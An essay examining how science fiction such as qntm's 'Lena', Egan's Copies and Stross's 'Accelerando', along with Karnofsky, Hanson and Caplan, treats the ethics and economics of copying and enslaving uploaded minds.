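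A full-time human job takes about 2,000 hours a year. To get that much good work, the employer would need twenty to thirty fresh instances, each starting from the same day in 2031 and lasting eight to thirteen subjective days. Running one after another at a hundred times normal speed, they could finish the year's work in two and a half days. The employer has a strong incentive to stop each instance before he rebels and start the next.

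By the article's estimate, 6.5 to 10 million instances are running at any moment. At normal speed, they would together live through 6.5 to 10 million subjective years in each calendar year. According to the article, running millions of uploads at a hundred times normal speed became possible towards the end of Acevedo's life. At that speed, the same number of instances would live through 650 million to a billion subjective years in each calendar year.

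The article puts the total so far at more than 152 billion subjective years, not counting illegal modified copies. Everyone now alive on Earth would together take about eighteen years to live through that much time. A steady population of MMAcevedos running at a hundred times normal speed would need between 152 and 234 years to reach that total, which seems too long for the story's timeline. Either many instances run faster than that, or there used to be more of them.

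Speed therefore matters as much as the number of instances. A government that capped the number of copies at ten million would achieve little if owners could still run them faster. If they ran as slowly as Egan's Copies, seventeen times slower than a living brain, the same ten million would together experience fewer than 600,000 years in a calendar year.

### Readers' objections

Some readers find the industry hard to believe. In *Lena by qntm (2021)*, a Hacker News discussion that stickynotememo started in 2026, TophWells finds it odd that operators repeat the cooperation procedure every time an upload starts, when they could do it once, save the upload in its compliant state and copy that.

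This is a good objection to the treatment of the other uploads. It matters less for MMAcevedo, who needs so little persuasion that he can spend 99.4 per cent of his running time on suitable work. If the operators started each instance from a saved state in which he already believed the lie about 2033, they wouldn't have to repeat it, but he would still wear out after a week or two. TophWells doesn't think the gap matters, because the story is a parable about slavery and labour rights, and mentions a later essay in which qntm also denies that the story is about uploading.

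Another objection is that nobody would need to enslave a scanned brain if ordinary software could do the job. The article recommends MMAcevedo for analysing businesses and writing reports, and language models now do much of that work without a brain scan. "Lena" has aged badly as a forecast of office work, but its explanation of why people keep using MMAcevedo is still plausible. Newer images outperform him, partly because he knows nothing of the world after 2031, but he is free and pleasant to deal with, and his behaviour is well known. Offices have kept old programs for decades for much the same reasons.

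It is harder to say whether a society would allow any of this. Some readers can't imagine ordinary people accepting it, while others answer that they accept factory farming and once accepted slavery. The MetaFilter user notoriety public wrote "The uploading is far-fetched. The inhumanity is not" in the thread *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), siding with the second group.

The comparison with farming is imperfect because an upload, unlike a pig, can explain why he wants to leave. But enslaved people could explain this too, and slaveholders found reasons not to listen. An upload would be even easier to ignore, since the owner can switch him off mid-sentence and start again with a copy who hasn't begun to complain. Human rights groups in the story oppose the scan, without success.

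Self-interest might not protect uploads either. Franklin gave the lobsters a contract because he expected to be an upload himself one day. By the time the article in "Lena" is written, people know what happens to uploads, and anyone with a choice has good reason to avoid being scanned. People in a position to change the law would then be the least likely to need its protection.

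## How alignment writers have used these works in arguing about copying

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued on his blog Cold Takes in 2021 that this could be the most important century in history, partly because it might produce "digital people". He uses the term for realistic computer simulations of persons, including uploads. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky (2021) thinks a world full of them could be very good or very bad, and that the rules set early on might determine which.

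The moral part of Karnofsky's argument requires digital people to be conscious. Besides the thought experiment about replacing neurons one by one, Cold Takes has one in which Karnofsky talks to an exact digital copy of himself. The copy insists that he is conscious, even after Karnofsky proves to him that he is software, because Karnofsky would do the same. Both reason alike from the same facts, so Karnofsky asks what grounds he could have for thinking the copy wrong. A sceptic can answer that Karnofsky has real experience and the copy only talks as if he did, but must then admit that the same processing, without any experience, would have produced everything Karnofsky has said about his own experience.

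If digital people are conscious, it matters who runs the computer. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine the rule "Whoever owns a server can run whatever they want on it". Under that rule, people could experiment on copies, force them to work, or release one as open source for anyone to duplicate and abuse. Each instance uses processor time, so large-scale abuse would have to be profitable or very cheap.

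Here he recommends a "very short story" that he calls chilling, without giving its title or author. He may mean "Lena", which fits the description and which qntm had put online earlier that year. He uses the story to illustrate his argument, which doesn't depend on it. He credits a nonfiction book, Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, with inspiring much of the essay.

Karnofsky wants rights to come first because a digital society could be very hard to reform. Its rulers wouldn't have to age or die. They could program the server to return to an earlier state whenever someone else was about to take power, and the server might be light-years from anyone who objected. The same technique could protect rights permanently, much as Konishi's operating system does in *Diaspora*. A more ordinary reason to hurry is that a law passed after a file has leaked can punish people for running it but can't get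 every copy back.

### Conditions for making a copy

In Karnofsky's optimistic scenario, digital people may copy themselves as long as each copy gets the same protections as any other new digital person. These include a guaranteed long life, an honest explanation of their situation, and a bank account with some money in it. Copies have their own rights and owe their creators nothing.

Under these rules, Durham's Copy would have had a working exit, and nobody could have lied to Acevedo about the date. The rules might not have helped Amber in *Accelerando*, because Sirhan was claiming a debt owed to him and her original was dead.

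The guarantee also needs a minimum speed. Otherwise, someone could promise a copy forty calendar years and run it at a thousandth of normal speed, giving it about two weeks of subjective time. If the rule counted only subjective time, an owner could run the copy through decades of life and finish with it in an afternoon, and the copy could hardly have known anyone outside.

The rule also doesn't set a maximum population. Suppose a digital person can save enough in ten years to pay for one copy's guarantee, and every copy does the same. The population then doubles every decade. Karnofsky expects many digital people to work on making computers cheaper, which would shorten the doubling time. He also warns that people could race to copy themselves and dominate the population. Requiring a long guarantee would slow them down, but the richest could still come to dominate.

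### One day in a hotel room

Karnofsky also expects people to make temporary copies, which would do a job and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly to save money. Five hundred retired copies running at a thousandth of normal speed would need half as much computing power as one person at full speed. So a person could afford to have hundreds of copies try different approaches to a problem and then duplicate whichever copy did best.

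In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky explores why anyone would accept such a role, starting with a harsher case in which the copy exists for a single day. He asks the reader to imagine having a report due, hiring a copying company, half listening to the explanation and going to bed. The copy wakes in a hotel room and gets a video call from the other version, who asks for the first half of the report. The copy protests that they wanted to make a copy, not be one.

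The other version promises the copy dinner with friends after it writes the report. The copy will then go to sleep for good, but this is supposedly no worse than an ordinary night, since somebody with the same memories, minus one day, will wake up in the morning. If the copy refuses to write the report, it gets no dinner and still ends that night. The other version mentions retirement in a slower community only when the copy still resists. The copy doesn't want that either, so the other version finally offers to let it stay at normal speed, as a kind of identical twin. In that case, neither of them may ever make a temporary copy again.

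The other version tells the copy, "We signed up for this!", and the copy remembers signing. But it had imagined being the permanent one, as Durham's Copy had when he agreed to his scan. Karnofsky thinks most people would rehearse this conversation before going ahead, and that the company should ideally require them to. Rehearsing would make the agreement better informed. The agreement might reasonably commit the copy to a day's work, but hardly to dying at bedtime, which no ordinary employment contract could demand.

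The comparison with sleep doesn't help much. People remember the previous day when they wake, but nobody will remember the copy's day, even if the copy falls in love at dinner.

Letting the copy stay is better than holding them to the signed agreement, because they decide after learning that they are the copy. The original also gives something up if the copy stays, so people have a reason to fork only when they expect their copy to cooperate. In a footnote to the final section of the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky points out that people can judge this by examining their own minds, since the copy will start with the same one. But the order of the offers gives the most obliging copies the worst terms, because a copy who gives in when offered dinner never hears about retirement or staying on. Someone with no stake in the report should explain all the choices at the start.

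Karnofsky apologises in advance for any accidental plagiarism of science fiction, which he thinks is fairly likely. He doesn't name a story, so the resemblance to Durham's Copy may be a coincidence.

### Why pay might fall to the cost of running a mind

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published *The Age of Em* in 2016. The book describes a society in which ems, short for emulations, do nearly all the work. He predicts that most of them will earn barely enough to keep running.

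He assumes that ems can do almost any job a human can. Training a person takes decades, but copying a trained em costs almost nothing, so an extra worker costs only the hardware, power and cooling. If an em earns $100 a day and costs $10 a day to run, a second copy can offer to do the same work for $90 and still have $80 left over, and a third can offer to do it for $80. As long as pay is above $10, somebody gains by starting another copy, so pay keeps falling until it is close to $10. If computers are scarce, their rent may rise to meet the wage instead, and the hardware's owner takes the difference.

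Even if most ems refused to copy themselves, this result would not change, because copies of a few willing minds could fill every vacancy. Egan's contented citizens in *Diaspora* face the same difficulty.

Hanson's argument also depends on governments not interfering, and he says he assumes society will mostly fail to prevent outcomes many people would regret. Karnofsky's rule would interfere by making whoever starts a copy pay for a long life instead of a day's computing. Wages would then have to stay high enough to cover that cost. But a country without the rule could sell the same work for less, so the rule would have to apply nearly everywhere.

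### Choosing the most obedient

Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, criticised the book at length on Econlib. Hanson often infers how ems will behave from how humans behave, but he also predicts that employers will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of humans. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with little private life who serve without complaint. If they did, most of what Hanson infers from ordinary human behaviour would be wrong.

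This also makes consent less reassuring. In *Permutation City*, Peer edits his mood before agreeing to be copied, but an employer with a large library of scans could pick someone who always agrees, without editing anybody. In "Lena", Acevedo is valuable to his operators partly because of his good mood. Such a person's consent could be sincere and still be little evidence of whether most people would accept the job.

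Docile workers might be less useful, since a worker who never argues may not point out a mistake. In replies to reader comments, Hanson says controlling ems wouldn't always be easy, and compares it with shareholders' control over public companies. Another reader suggests switching on a chef for one recipe and then switching them off. Hanson answers that workers in many jobs become more useful as they learn about their customers, tools and suppliers. That is a reason to keep some copies running, but it wouldn't protect a chef who is needed for only one recipe.

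Hanson and Caplan also disagree about how bad an em's life would be. Hanson says even poor ems needn't suffer hunger, illness or exhaustion, and could look forward to a comfortable retirement. He argues that employers today rarely use pain to motivate skilled workers, so they would rarely use it on ems. Caplan replies that employers hold back because free workers would quit, and that fear of execution motivated Stalin's skilled nuclear scientists well enough. Hanson's comparison with today's workers works for ems who can leave, while Caplan's comparison with Stalin's scientists works for ems whose owners hold the copying right and control the server. Caplan's two objections are also in tension, because employers who had chosen the most willing minds would have less need to threaten them.

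Hanson hopes that ems will leave biological humans' property alone, much as workers today don't rob retirees. Caplan answers that ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human wealth, the risk would be around 40 per cent per human year. That implies about a hundred generations a year, each with the same chance regardless of what earlier ones did. The risk might fall as ems got used to leaving human property alone, and Caplan thinks docile ems would be harmless.

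### Can a story be evidence?

Hanson contrasts his search for "realistic social implications" with the work of writers who set dramatic stories among ems, and complains that science fiction makes our descendants too much like us. Karnofsky also distinguishes Hanson's book from fiction, saying it aims at accurate prediction rather than entertainment. But he finds it too specific, and doesn't expect a real world of digital people to have much in common with it. Another of Caplan's readers, Bill Woolsey, says it looks like science-fiction world-building without the plot or characters. Readers can more easily find the assumption they disagree with when a forecast has no characters, though leaving them out doesn't make the forecast accurate.

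Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objects to arguing from stories in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He had coined the phrase in a talk four years earlier, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461. He points out that a forecaster can give several outcomes and a probability for each, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details. Readers then remember the outcome and its details together, as if they were a single real event.

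Yudkowsky measures the problem in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. He treats the future in *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, or one of roughly a million trillion trillion possibilities. Most of the work is finding a reason to consider that one at all, and people who start by debating "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" skip that step.

Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that brain implants wouldn't make people much cleverer, Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that the character didn't exist. He does allow that Vinge's decision to write the character that way could count as some evidence, because it hints at what Vinge expected.

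qntm has Acevedo rebel after a few hundred hours of work, and Egan has fifteen per cent of old and dying Copies choose to stop. Both writers made these figures up, so by this standard neither should be quoted in a policy debate as evidence of how real uploads would behave.

### What Stross and qntm say they meant

The weight a novelist's expectations deserve depends partly on whether the novelist was trying to predict anything. In *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction...*, Stross calls writers like himself popular entertainers who need to earn a living, and says "any foresight is strictly coincidental". *Accelerando* is better evidence about the dotcom boom than about the century it describes, since Stross told AFP that in it he was trying to "bottle up all the future shock" of his time as an overworked programmer at a dotcom-era startup.

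In February 2022, Charles Stross joined the MetaFilter thread *I am just a science fiction writer* to complain about fan mail from readers who take his novel *Accelerando* for a utopia. He wrote that by the end of the book, 99.9 per cent of humanity is extinct and the survivors are "living like rats in the walls". Boucher and McAvan describe a widely held view that technology billionaires have misread dystopian fiction in general in the same way.

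Readers who find the ending cheerful may be careless, but some may disagree with Stross about who counts as humanity. Anyone who regards the vast minds of the inner solar system as our descendants could call the ending a success. Caplan disagrees with Hanson on the same point. Hanson calls ems "your descendants," but Caplan thinks the word applies only to biological people. Stross's comment is good evidence of what he intended, but it can't settle who counts as humanity.

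The MetaFilter thread began with an essay in which qntm denies that "Lena" is about uploading. Two readers there admitted that they had missed the point of "Lena", and one blamed a habit of getting lost in the story. In *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, Mercator (2023) reads the story as meant to explore dehumanisation and automation through uploads. He also compares how characters in the story use a brain image as a tool with how people use generative AI.

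We can respect qntm's purpose and still use the story to think about uploads. Part of what happens to Acevedo depends on copying and has no equivalent in any present-day workplace. An employer can wear out a courier and hire another, but can't restart the first one from a cheerful morning before he knew what the job was like.

### What a story can do without being a forecast

A MetaFilter user called straight replied that good science fiction can also speculate about possible future problems, and that this is worth doing. A story can point out an incentive without showing how likely anyone is to act on it. In "Lena", owners gain by replacing each worker before he rebels, as long as restarting is cheap and no law protects him. A reader can check that reasoning without believing the story's account of New Mexico in 2031. The reasoning is as strong as its assumptions, and a writer could make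 the same point in a memo.

A story is weaker evidence that something is possible, because an author can leave out whatever wouldn't work. The plot of "Lena" doesn't depend on anyone being able to build Acevedo's scanner. The story may not fully explain the operators' incentives either. TophWells asked why they didn't just save a copy that was already compliant.

Yudkowsky's deeper worry is that a story determines which questions people ask. Someone who first encounters copying in "Lena" will probably ask how to protect Acevedo from his owners. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom worry instead about how much the copies could fairly demand from everyone else. Mass-produced digital minds might gain enormous benefits from relatively few resources, which could give them very strong claims to those resources. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin also discuss this in *Digital Minds*,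 quoting a passage about how rapid reproduction could let such minds quickly outnumber humans and so strengthen their collective claims.

If the money that supports one biological person could keep a thousand uploads each just as happy, someone who counts everyone's welfare equally would have a reason to spend it on the uploads, even if they all came from one person who chose to make copies. Karnofsky's rule protects each upload from an owner, but it also gives each one full rights, so every new copy adds to what the group can claim.
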